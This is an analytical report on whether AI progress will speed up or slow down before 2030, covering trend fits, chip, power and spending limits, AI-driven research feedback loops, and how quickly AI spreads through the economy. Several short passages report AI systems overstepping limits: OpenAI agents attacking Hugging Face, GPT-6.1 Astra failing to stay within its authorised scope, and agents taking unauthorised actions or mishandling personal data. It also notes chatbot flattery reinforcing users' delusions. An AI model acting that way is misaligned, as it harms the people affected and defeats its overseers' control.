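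The same difficulty affects METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and has a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae notes METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the ratio. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-off jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at the old rate. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

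dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a mixture of the two, a jump plus growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit it well. Over three years, the index would rise about 87 points at METR's estimated new pace of about 29 points a year, 75 at 1.63 times the earlier pace, and 46 at the earlier pace. These are informal fits to a few data points, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that might show which fit is right.

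### Guessing how long a trend will last

Somebody who knows nothing about a trend except its age can still make a rough guess. Astral Codex Ten recommends Lindy's law, by which a trend that has lasted a years has an even chance of lasting another a. In its simplest mathematical form, the chance of lasting at least s more years is

a / (a + s)

The essay dates the AI trend to 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026, and uses Lindy's law to calculate a 22 per cent chance that it ends within two years. By late 2026 the trend is nearly eight years old, and the same method gives it a 73 per cent chance of lasting the roughly three years to the start of 2030. But the faster trend since 2024 is only about three years old, so its chance is 50 per cent. Lindy's law doesn't determine which trend to use, so even this minimal method leaves a wide range. It still puts the burden of proof on anyone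 who is sure either that growth will stop next year or that the recent pace will last until 2030.

The better remedy is to know something about the process. Sandberg and colleagues generated five noisy points from the early part of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the analyst didn't know the growth rate and 1.04 when the analyst did. Single estimates were much less reliable than these averages, and the analyst already knew that the curve was logistic, which nobody knows for AI.

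Knowing the ceiling independently would help more, as knowing the size of the population does in an epidemic. Nobody has found an equivalent limit for the length of task an AI can complete. But researchers can estimate how many chips factories will produce, how much electricity data centres can get and how long investors will keep paying.

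## What could slow or speed the trend before 2030

S-curve fits can't show when AI's growth will end, so forecasters look at what drives it. Developers need more money, chips, electricity, data and researchers every year.

Benjamin Todd's *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (80,000 Hours, first published March 2025, updated October 2026) estimates when shortages of these inputs would start to slow AI progress. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that encourages people to work on reducing the risks of AI, so it has an interest in making the next few years seem decisive. But Todd gives his figures and assumptions, so readers can check them. The table combines his limits and dates with growth rates from Bengio and colleagues and from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

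| Input | Recent growth | Main limit | When it would bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | AI revenue more than triples each year | What companies earn and investors will risk | Depends on revenue |
| Chips | Computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year | Chip factories and the machines inside them | About 2028 to 2029 |
| Power | AI chips on course for 4% or more of US electricity by 2028 | New power plants | Between 2028 and 2030 |
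| Data | Training datasets grow 2.5-fold a year | Tasks whose results nobody can check quickly | No agreed date |
| Researchers | Staff at leading companies grows two- to threefold a year | Supply of talented people | Early 2030s |

### Testing the spending trend

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on AI data centres. That was 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). One way to test such a trend is to extend it until it collides with something larger. After three more years at the same rate, the four companies' spending in 2029 would be

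$725 billion · 1.77³ ≈ $4.0 trillion

The United States produces a little over $30 trillion of goods and services a year, and ordinary growth and inflation would raise that to about $36 trillion by 2029. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 77 per cent a year, it would equal 11 per cent of American output in 2029, up from about 2 per cent in 2026. In 2030 they would spend about $7 trillion, roughly as much as all private investment in the country, including new houses and factories. Some of the money goes abroad, so the comparison isn't exact, but that growth rate almost certainly can't last until 2030 unless AI makes the whole economy much larger. Slower growth could last. At 30 per cent a year, the companies would spend about $1.6 trillion in 2029, between 4 and 5 per cent of output.

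The largest cloud companies will need outside money much sooner. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that their capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow by the end of 2026. AI developers' spending is growing even faster. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its compute spending is quadrupling every year. After three more years at that rate, it would be spending about $2.5 trillion a year.

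Investors will provide such sums only if they expect revenue to follow. 80,000 Hours puts frontier AI revenue at around $100 billion a year and finds that it grew threefold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and 5.5-fold so far in 2026. At threefold growth, revenue would reach $2.7 trillion by the autumn of 2029, still less than the four companies' projected spending. At 5.5-fold growth, it would reach about $17 trillion, more than a tenth of today's world output. Todd thinks that even $10 trillion would probably require systems that can do most remote work. Anyone who extends the spending trend to 2030 to predict economic change is therefore already assuming much of that change.

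### Chips, power, data and people

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all of the world's leading AI chips. Supply has grown quickly because AI chips took over production capacity that had mostly served mobile phones. They now use around half of TSMC's most advanced capacity, according to 80,000 Hours, so that share can double only once more. After that, supply can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and ASML makes all of them.

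Todd estimates that ASML, at full capacity, might allow world chip production to grow by only 20 per cent a year from 2029. If chips also become 30 per cent more efficient each year, computing power would grow by a factor of 1.56 a year (1.2 × 1.3). It would then double in nearly 19 months, up from about seven. The estimate rests partly on remarks by one industry analyst, and Todd concedes that trillions of dollars in AI revenue might raise this limit. By comparison, TSMC's capital spending over the past five years totalled only $150 billion.

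Power is easier to buy. Running ten times as many chips as the United States is on course to have in 2028 would take at least 40 per cent of its electricity and require many new power plants. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price. Local opposition may be harder to overcome. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects worth $85 billion have fallen through in three years, but that is less than an eighth of what the four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, so the effect on national supply is still small.

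Developers have partly made up for the shortage of training text by having models produce their own data. A model attempts thousands of math problems, and developers train the next model on the correct solutions. This works less well for business strategy, where it may take years to learn whether an answer was good. A shortage of data could therefore slow AI progress in office work long before it slows progress in mathematics.

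Progress could also slow because reinforcement learning, the method behind these gains, now uses most training compute and can grow only as fast as the total. In 2024 it used a tiny fraction, so developers could expand it much faster. *METR Time Horizons* expected the current limit to cause a slowdown, but METR's November measurements don't yet show one.

According to Todd, researchers are the last input to run short. Each improvement in algorithms makes the next one harder to find, so developers need more and more researchers to keep the same pace. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 30,000 employees by 2029, which a rich company could manage, but the one after that would require 300,000.

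### How much training compute by 2030

Bengio and colleagues report forecasts that the computing power used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits in energy, chips or data. They also calculate that growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year would increase it roughly 3,000-fold, and they don't reconcile the two figures. The second is about 24 times the first, a difference of about two years' growth at that rate.

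A 125-fold increase over the four years from early 2026 is about 3.3-fold a year, which matches the recent growth of the world's AI computing capacity. The smaller figure is easier to believe because training compute can't outgrow the chip supply indefinitely.

Better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. Bengio and colleagues expect training to become two to six times as efficient each year. Over four years, that would make a 125-fold increase in computing power equivalent to an increase of 2,000-fold to about 160,000-fold. This uncertainty about algorithms is larger than the gap between 125 and 3,000, and it depends heavily on how much AI can help with the research.

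### Todd's argument about 2030

Todd, writing for 80,000 Hours, argues that investment and research staff can't keep growing at their present rates much beyond 2030. By then, either AI earns enough to pay for its next round of training and does much of the research itself, or progress slows. He expects the outcome to become clear between 2028 and 2032. He estimates that if growth in both computing power and the number of researchers slows dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

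Assuming no major pause, he gives a 40 per cent chance to AI having transformative effects within the next few years. He gives 30 per cent to a slower path that leads to such effects before 2036, and 30 per cent to everything else, including decades in which AI remains a tool for clearly defined tasks. He admits that his estimates can easily shift by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

The argument is right about the direction of the inputs, but the choice between acceleration and slowdown is too stark. Computing power that grows by half every year is still growing, and AI could do enough research to offset part of a slowdown without causing an acceleration. Todd himself expects any slowdown to be gradual.

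His turning point also matters more for the 2030s than for 2030. If time horizons double every four months until the end of 2028, and scarce chips then slow growth to two-fifths of that pace, the horizon on 1 January 2030 would be 3.5 times shorter than without the slowdown. That difference is small compared with the 400-fold range between trend projections for that date. By the start of 2032, the horizon would be about 40 times shorter.

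### When AI speeds up AI research

AI already helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this research feedback loop must be for progress to keep accelerating even if developers add no more people or chips. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

r · u · c > 1

Here r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that eventually follows from 1 per cent more research effort. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1. The number c is how many points the Epoch Capabilities Index rises when algorithms become e times (about 2.7 times) as efficient, which is about 6.5. The least certain number is u, the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the index. With these values of r and c, u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

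To gain one point, developers need algorithms that are roughly 15 per cent more efficient. If the better model then raises research effort by less than 15 per cent, the next point will take longer to reach.

The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. At 15 per cent a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

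The result is fragile, though. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one estimate they cite suggests, r would rise to 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9 per cent is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. The loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but it is getting stronger.

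*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the reproduction number, a measure from the study of epidemics, to AI self-improvement. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. Development could pass that threshold before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can also be rapid below it.

### Why more AI researchers might not be enough

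AI may be able to improve only part of the research. Suppose the cost of training a model has two equal parts, and AI can reduce only one of them. Even if that part becomes free, the total cost only halves, so progress speeds up for a while and then stalls. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt".

Ideas also need testing. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. Without extra chips, a million AI systems doing research would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. If experiments are as important as this suggests, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research depends on the same chip factories as the rest of AI development.

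Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds a limit that would apply even with plenty of chips. He is an economist at Epoch AI and one of Cunningham's co-authors. Adding researchers speeds up progress less when teams make the same discovery or when some experiments can't begin until others have finished. For example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. But economic models usually assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion.

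Progress then depends on how quickly people improve the tools for dividing up research and combining the results. If these tools improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, progress can still explode. If they improve more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than the technology itself, the explosion comes more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

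Researchers have barely studied which of these is true. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see when extra agents stop helping. He still thinks automated research will probably lead to an explosion, partly because AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous.

### The dispute over Anthropic's pace

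Anthropic has repeatedly reported that its models don't dramatically speed up its research. In July, it judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model in September, described the acceleration as in line with current trends.

In November, Anthropic again decided that a new model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed its threshold for acceleration. Only days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Zvi objects in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic couldn't be confident in its decision so soon after that estimate. METR's figure refers to a more advanced internal model, but Zvi considers the two reasonably close in capability. The estimate has a wide margin of error, so his objection to Anthropic's confidence is fair, but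 the estimate doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong.

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 expert workshop, describes some observers who see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Faster coding alone can't show which view is right. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time, making it ten times as fast doesn't quite double the researcher's output.

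### Pauses and self-defeating forecasts

Companies and governments can also slow AI progress on purpose, and OpenAI did so several times in 2026. In August it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra would reach the "critical" level of cyber risk. It then paused internal Astra work that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). After its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

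In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

None of this delayed the public release of frontier models for long. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Anthropic, despite its chief executive's call for a slowdown, announced two new models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026), quoting TechCrunch, notes that this was Anthropic's first release since METR's report on the acceleration, published four days earlier.

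If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a two-week halt to all progress would leave them about 8 per cent shorter than they would otherwise have been, and a one-year halt would leave them a tenth as long. Trend lines follow the best model from any company, so a pause by one developer has little effect on them unless its rivals stop too.

Still, these decisions show that a forecast can change what it predicts. OpenAI forecast a dangerous capability in its warning about Astra and restricted work on the model because of it. If such precautions succeed, the predicted harm never happens and the forecast looks mistaken. Optimistic forecasts can instead help make themselves true. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI companies are financed largely by investors' expectations rather than current revenue. A widely believed prediction of rapid progress therefore helps fund the chips that make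 that progress possible.

Todd avoids part of the problem by making his odds conditional on no major pause, but this means nobody can properly score them if a pause happens. Some decisions that matter have little to do with AI, such as whether China invades Taiwan. An invasion would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. In February 2025, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of one before 2030 at 25 per cent.

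### Slower or faster by 2030?

Progress could slow because developers are using up several one-time sources of growth. AI already takes half of the most advanced chip capacity, reinforcement learning already uses most training compute, and the largest firms are about to spend more than their cash flow. Todd thinks the strongest case against rapid progress is that AI might master every task with a clear right answer but remain poor at long, messy projects. Revenue would then stop growing, cheaper rivals would catch up, and investors would lose interest.

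People who expect an acceleration reply that similar warnings in 2024 proved wrong when reasoning models arrived and progress sped up. Todd counts one such new driver of progress every one or two years. He cites forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who estimate that AI has made coders at AI companies about twice as productive. If the trend they project holds, coders would be 20 times as productive in 2028, enough to noticeably accelerate AI progress.

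Figures from Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough comparison of the effects of compute and algorithms. If each e-fold (about 2.7-fold) increase in training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds 6.5 points to the Epoch index, then compute that grows four- to fivefold a year adds nine or ten points a year, and efficiency that triples each year adds about seven. Together they add 16 to 18 points a year, slightly more than the index's actual gain of 14 to 16.

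| Change | Effect on the index by the start of 2030 | In years of recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute falls to 1.56-fold during 2029 | about 7 points lower | half a year lost |
| Training compute stops growing at the start of 2028 | about 20 points lower | just over a year lost |
| The faster pace METR estimated at Anthropic lasts three years | about 40 points higher | more than two and a half years gained |

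The first two rows understate the loss, because researchers with fewer chips would also find fewer improvements in algorithms. The last row extends an uncertain estimate of one company's pace, measured on its own version of the index, so it is closer to an upper bound than a forecast. But the comparison suggests that chip and power shortages alone would slow progress only a little before 2030. A large net slowdown by then would more likely come from investors losing confidence or from several governments and companies agreeing to stop. An acceleration could be larger than either, though it might be mostly confined to tasks whose results a computer can check.

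## From capable systems to a changed society

A forecaster who correctly predicts what AI can do in 2030 still won't know how people will live and work that year. An AI system that can assess insurance claims, for example, must also do so reliably, and the insurer must reorganise its departments around it. Regulators and courts must accept decisions that no employee made. Rivals then copy the system or undercut the insurer, and customers may use AI themselves to write longer and more persuasive claims. Each of these steps takes time, and any of them can stall while the AI keeps improving.

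### Doing a task reliably

Suppose the insurer's system gets 95 per cent of claims right, but nobody can tell in advance which ones it gets wrong. A clerk then has to check them all. If checking takes a third as long as assessing a claim from scratch, and she redoes the 5 per cent that are wrong, the work goes 2.6 times as fast. Raising the accuracy to 99 per cent increases that only to 2.9 times. If the insurer then trusts the system enough to check only one claim in ten, the work goes nearly 30 times as fast. That decision depends on what a mistake costs and who pays for it, as well as on the error rate.

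*AI's Reliability Gap* describes a 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues, who measured the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy. Reliability lagged far behind accuracy, and in some respects didn't improve at all as models became more advanced. Small changes in how data were named or formatted confused the agents. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 committed medium- or high-severity safety violations, such as failing to protect personal data or taking unauthorised actions, on 6 per cent of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 12 per cent. Newer models have since replaced both. The study's co-authors include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the best-known advocates of the view that AI will spread slowly, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). The study supports their view, but an insurer would worry about a 6 per cent violation rate regardless of who measured it.

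Employees also have to learn when to rely on AI. Sarma and colleagues cite a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants using GPT-4 completed more tasks, and did them better, when the work was within the model's ability. On tasks beyond its ability, they did substantially worse than colleagues without AI. Every new model changes which tasks AI can do well, so employees have to keep relearning when to rely on it.

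### The bottleneck formula

Even a perfectly reliable system speeds up only the part of a process that it takes over. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument about adding processors to a computer, and it applies equally well to offices. If a share f of the working time becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

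Say a claim takes ten hours of work, with eight spent on paperwork and two on visiting the damaged house and negotiating with its owner. If AI makes the paperwork ten times faster, the paperwork takes 0.8 hours and the whole claim takes 2.8, which is about 3.6 times as fast as before. Even if the paperwork took no time, the visit and the negotiation would still take two hours, so the process can never become more than five times as fast.

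A further tenfold improvement in the AI would raise the speedup from 3.6 to only 4.8, while halving the time for the visit and the negotiation would raise it to 5.6. Once AI has taken over most of a process, the speedup depends more on what people still do than on how good the AI is at its part. Exponential growth in s then has almost no effect, so a forecaster needs to know how f will change.

The formula assumes that the process stays the same, but firms can redesign it. The insurer might accept a video instead of a visit, which would raise f from 80 to perhaps 95 per cent and the maximum speedup from five to 20 times. Such changes tend to happen abruptly, when a firm drops a step or a regulator stops requiring it, so output can grow very unevenly even when capability improves smoothly.

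### Much more code, slightly more software

Programmers have used AI more than almost any other profession, so their work shows how much of a gain from AI remains at the end of a process. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to 30 million contributions to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of new functions (small units of code) in the Python language in the United States.

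Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026 as they adopted three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. Comparing adopters with other developers at the same time would have been misleading, because many apparent non-adopters were probably using AI privately. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations.

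| Measure of activity | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that people still control, such as reviewing code and deciding when a product is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. At zero, the two would be useful only in fixed proportions, while above one, enough AI output could make up for any shortage of human effort.

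A simplified model with two equally important stages shows what 0.25 means. If A is the AI-assisted output of the first stage and H the human effort in the second, both starting at 1, final output is

(½ · A^(−3) + ½ · H^(−3))^(−1/3)

If A doubles and H stays the same, final output rises by 21 per cent. If A becomes infinite, output rises by only 26 per cent. The first doubling therefore provides about four-fifths of the gain possible from increasing A alone. After that, only more human effort, or AI that takes over the second stage too, would raise output much further.

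Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store but hardly at all on SourceForge. Use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people need time to discover the good ones. Similarly, a study that Demirer and colleagues cite found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while the books' average quality fell.

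The study was not a randomised experiment, so some of the measured gain may arise because developers adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and ran the same test on tools without AI, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. They also used internal data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells one of the tools. The marketplaces exclude software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may be. A 30 per cent increase in releases is a large gain for any industry, though far less than the figures for code suggest.

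An earlier randomised trial by METR found that experienced developers were 19 per cent slower with AI tools from early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved a lot since, so the 19 per cent figure is out of date. But the developers' mistaken belief is still a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

### Adoption, profits and young workers

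In the US Census Bureau's business survey, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to about 22 per cent in July 2026, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The share would reach about 43 per cent by the start of 2030 if it kept rising by half a percentage point a month, or about 63 per cent if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. Even at the faster rate, adoption would double about every 28 months, while the length of task that models can complete was recently doubling every 3.6 months. The survey also doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI, so a shop where one clerk drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its back office around AI.

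McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has little reason to understate that effect.

The flat share has at least two explanations. AI may not yet be worth much to most firms, or firms may be paying for retraining and new systems that will raise profits later. Economists call the second pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. Early profits would look the same in either case, so one flat year is weak evidence about 2030. If profits are still flat in 2028, after much more spending, the J-curve will be a weak explanation.

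The most disputed figures concern young workers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) finds that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19 per cent below that of their peers. Employers can produce such a gap by hiring fewer graduates, or by hiring more in other occupations, so the figure doesn't mean that they dismissed 19 per cent of these workers.

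The gap exists, but its cause is uncertain. Interest rates rose steeply from 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, which hurt young programmers regardless of AI. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared jobs within the same firms in their original 2025 study. That rules out shocks that hit a whole firm equally, but not a fall in demand for programmers in particular. Danish research cited by Sarma and colleagues found minimal effects on the labour market through early 2024, before capable agents existed. Even Brynjolfsson and his colleagues see no widespread displacement, as the title of their 2026 update states. Extending current employment trends is therefore not enough to support a forecast of mass unemployment by 2030.

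### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the main argument for slow change in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect profound effects, but over decades. They argue that a technology spreads in four stages, each with its own limit on speed. Narayanan illustrates the stages with programming in a set of slides based on the essay and with the same title. First, researchers develop a method, such as language models. Companies then turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters use the product to make simple apps, and eventually society adapts to the technology, perhaps with software personalised for everyone.

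Sarma and colleagues use electricity as their main precedent. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work. Research that Sarma and colleagues cite found that productivity rose two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The same delay after ChatGPT's release in 2022 would put the main gains from AI between 2042 and 2062.

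Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that "deployment is not diffusion". Hundreds of millions of people can get a new feature overnight and ignore it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day. Most American doctors use AI, according to a survey by the American Medical Association, but often to transcribe notes. Only 12 per cent asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation all make doctors cautious. Some institutions hardly change even when the benefits are obvious. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology.

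The original essay gives another example, a survey that *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, also cites but interprets differently. In 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If AI saved a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity would rise by 0.1 to 0.9 per cent. Use is probably heavier today. Both sides can cite the survey because it found that many people used AI, but only for a small share of working hours.

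### The case for fast diffusion

Critics reply that AI, unlike an electric motor, can help with its own adoption. A capable AI system could write the software that connects it to an insurer's old databases, train the staff and learn the job as a new employee would. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further, predicting that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and eventually become so capable that today's supposed limits no longer apply. An insurer that waits may also lose customers to competitors that adopt AI sooner. A new firm built around AI has no old departments to reorganise, though it still needs a licence and customers.

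AI adoption has been unusually fast by some measures. Bengio and colleagues report that it has been faster than adoption of the personal computer, with at least 700 million people using leading systems every week. More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably less than 10 per cent does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss the statistic that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, because curious people will try anything with enough publicity, and note that it then took about a year to reach 200 million. But ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so that slowdown was temporary.

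Revenue is better evidence of use than sign-ups are, because firms rarely keep paying for something they don't use. The leading AI companies' revenue has been tripling every year, which is exceptional, but the total is still only about a thousandth of world output.

The two sides disagree mainly about what causes delays. AI can remove delays that consist of mental work, such as rewriting old software or drafting a compliance manual. It can do much less about a union agreement, a court case or a drug trial in which doctors must wait years to see whether patients survive. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important limits lie outside the AI system and so remain even if AI improves itself. They concede in a footnote that self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong, but they wrote in 2025 that the field was "nowhere close" to it. That judgement looks weaker after METR's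 estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, though that progress still depends on human researchers.

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis is about diffusion, so test scores can't confirm or refute it. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, the two answered that it would look much like 2025. In late 2026 that still seems right for most employees, but not for those in computer security or at AI companies. Slow diffusion through 2030 is a safer assumption for hospitals, courts and construction than for software, customer service and other work that a firm can buy online and replace without anyone's permission.

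### What economists expect

Economists' estimates of how much AI will raise growth differ at least as widely. Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will take over by the average cost saving on those tasks. He estimates that firms will profitably use AI for 4.6 per cent of tasks within ten years, at an average saving of 14.4 per cent:

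0.046 · 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Productivity would be 0.66 per cent higher after a decade, a gain almost impossible to detect in the statistics. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put other published values into the same formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points every year, about ten times as much. Economists at Goldman Sachs (2023) estimated that AI could eventually do up to a quarter of current work and raise American productivity growth by just under 1.5 percentage points a year in the decade after firms adopt it widely. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, considers economic growth above 30 per cent a year plausible this century if AI can replace people in practically all work.

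None of these is a forecast for 2030 in particular. The last column of the table shows how much each yearly rate would add if it applied from the start of 2027 to the start of 2030. The figure for Davidson's case is based on an economy that would otherwise grow by 3 per cent a year.

| Estimate | Share of work AI takes over | Extra growth per year | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% | 0.07 points | 0.2% |
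| Aghion and Bunel (median) | Varies | 0.68 points | 2% |
| Goldman Sachs | Up to 25% | Just under 1.5 points | About 4.5% |
| Davidson's explosive growth | Practically all | 27 points | About 100% |

They differ most in their assumptions about how much of the economy's work AI will take over, and how soon. The bottleneck formula shows why this share matters. If AI made 4.6 per cent of all work completely free, output would rise by less than 5 per cent, however capable the AI was. If the share were 25 per cent, output could rise by at most a third. The limit disappears only as the share approaches 100 per cent, which is why forecasters who expect explosive growth assume that almost no work will still need people. Demirer and colleagues note that other economists, using more detailed models, have also found that fully automating only some tasks produces a finite gain if human and automated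 tasks depend on each other.

Acemoglu's number is probably too low now, because he based his estimate of cost savings on experiments with early chatbots. Goldman Sachs's yearly figure is probably too high for the next three years, because it applies only after widespread adoption, and fewer than a quarter of American firms were using AI in July 2026. Explosive growth by 2030 would require AI to take over most physical work as well as office work within about three years, and the adoption data show no sign of that.

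Growth statistics could also mislead in the short run. Building data centres counts towards output as soon as construction begins, whether or not the AI inside them ever raises productivity. A boom in 2028 might therefore reflect investors' expectations of AI rather than actual productivity gains.

### Political and cultural reactions

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published an essay describing the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but think his predictions about its social effects were wrong even about the direction of change, and he has agreed. Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Many experts warned that AI was about to be used to manipulate elections, but when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, this had not happened on the scale the experts feared. Few foresaw that so many people would become attached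 to AI companions, or that chatbots' flattery would reinforce some users' delusions.

Political reactions are hard to forecast partly because researchers can measure time horizons and revenue every few months and extend the trend, but nobody has a comparable measure of what voters will tolerate. Reactions also depend on which groups AI affects and whom they blame. Suppose the employment gap for young graduates doubles by 2028. One government might subsidise their wages, another might tax automation, and a third might blame immigration or interest rates. Economists disagree about what caused the present gap, so voters would probably disagree about the cause of a larger one.

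A single vivid event can also matter more than a trend. Early electrification caused several widely reported deaths, and public fear led governments to regulate electrical safety over the objections of the power companies. In 2025, a forecaster extending trends in hacking ability could have predicted that AI agents would soon be able to break into a real company, but not that they would attack Hugging Face in July 2026 or that OpenAI would respond by pausing some of its training.

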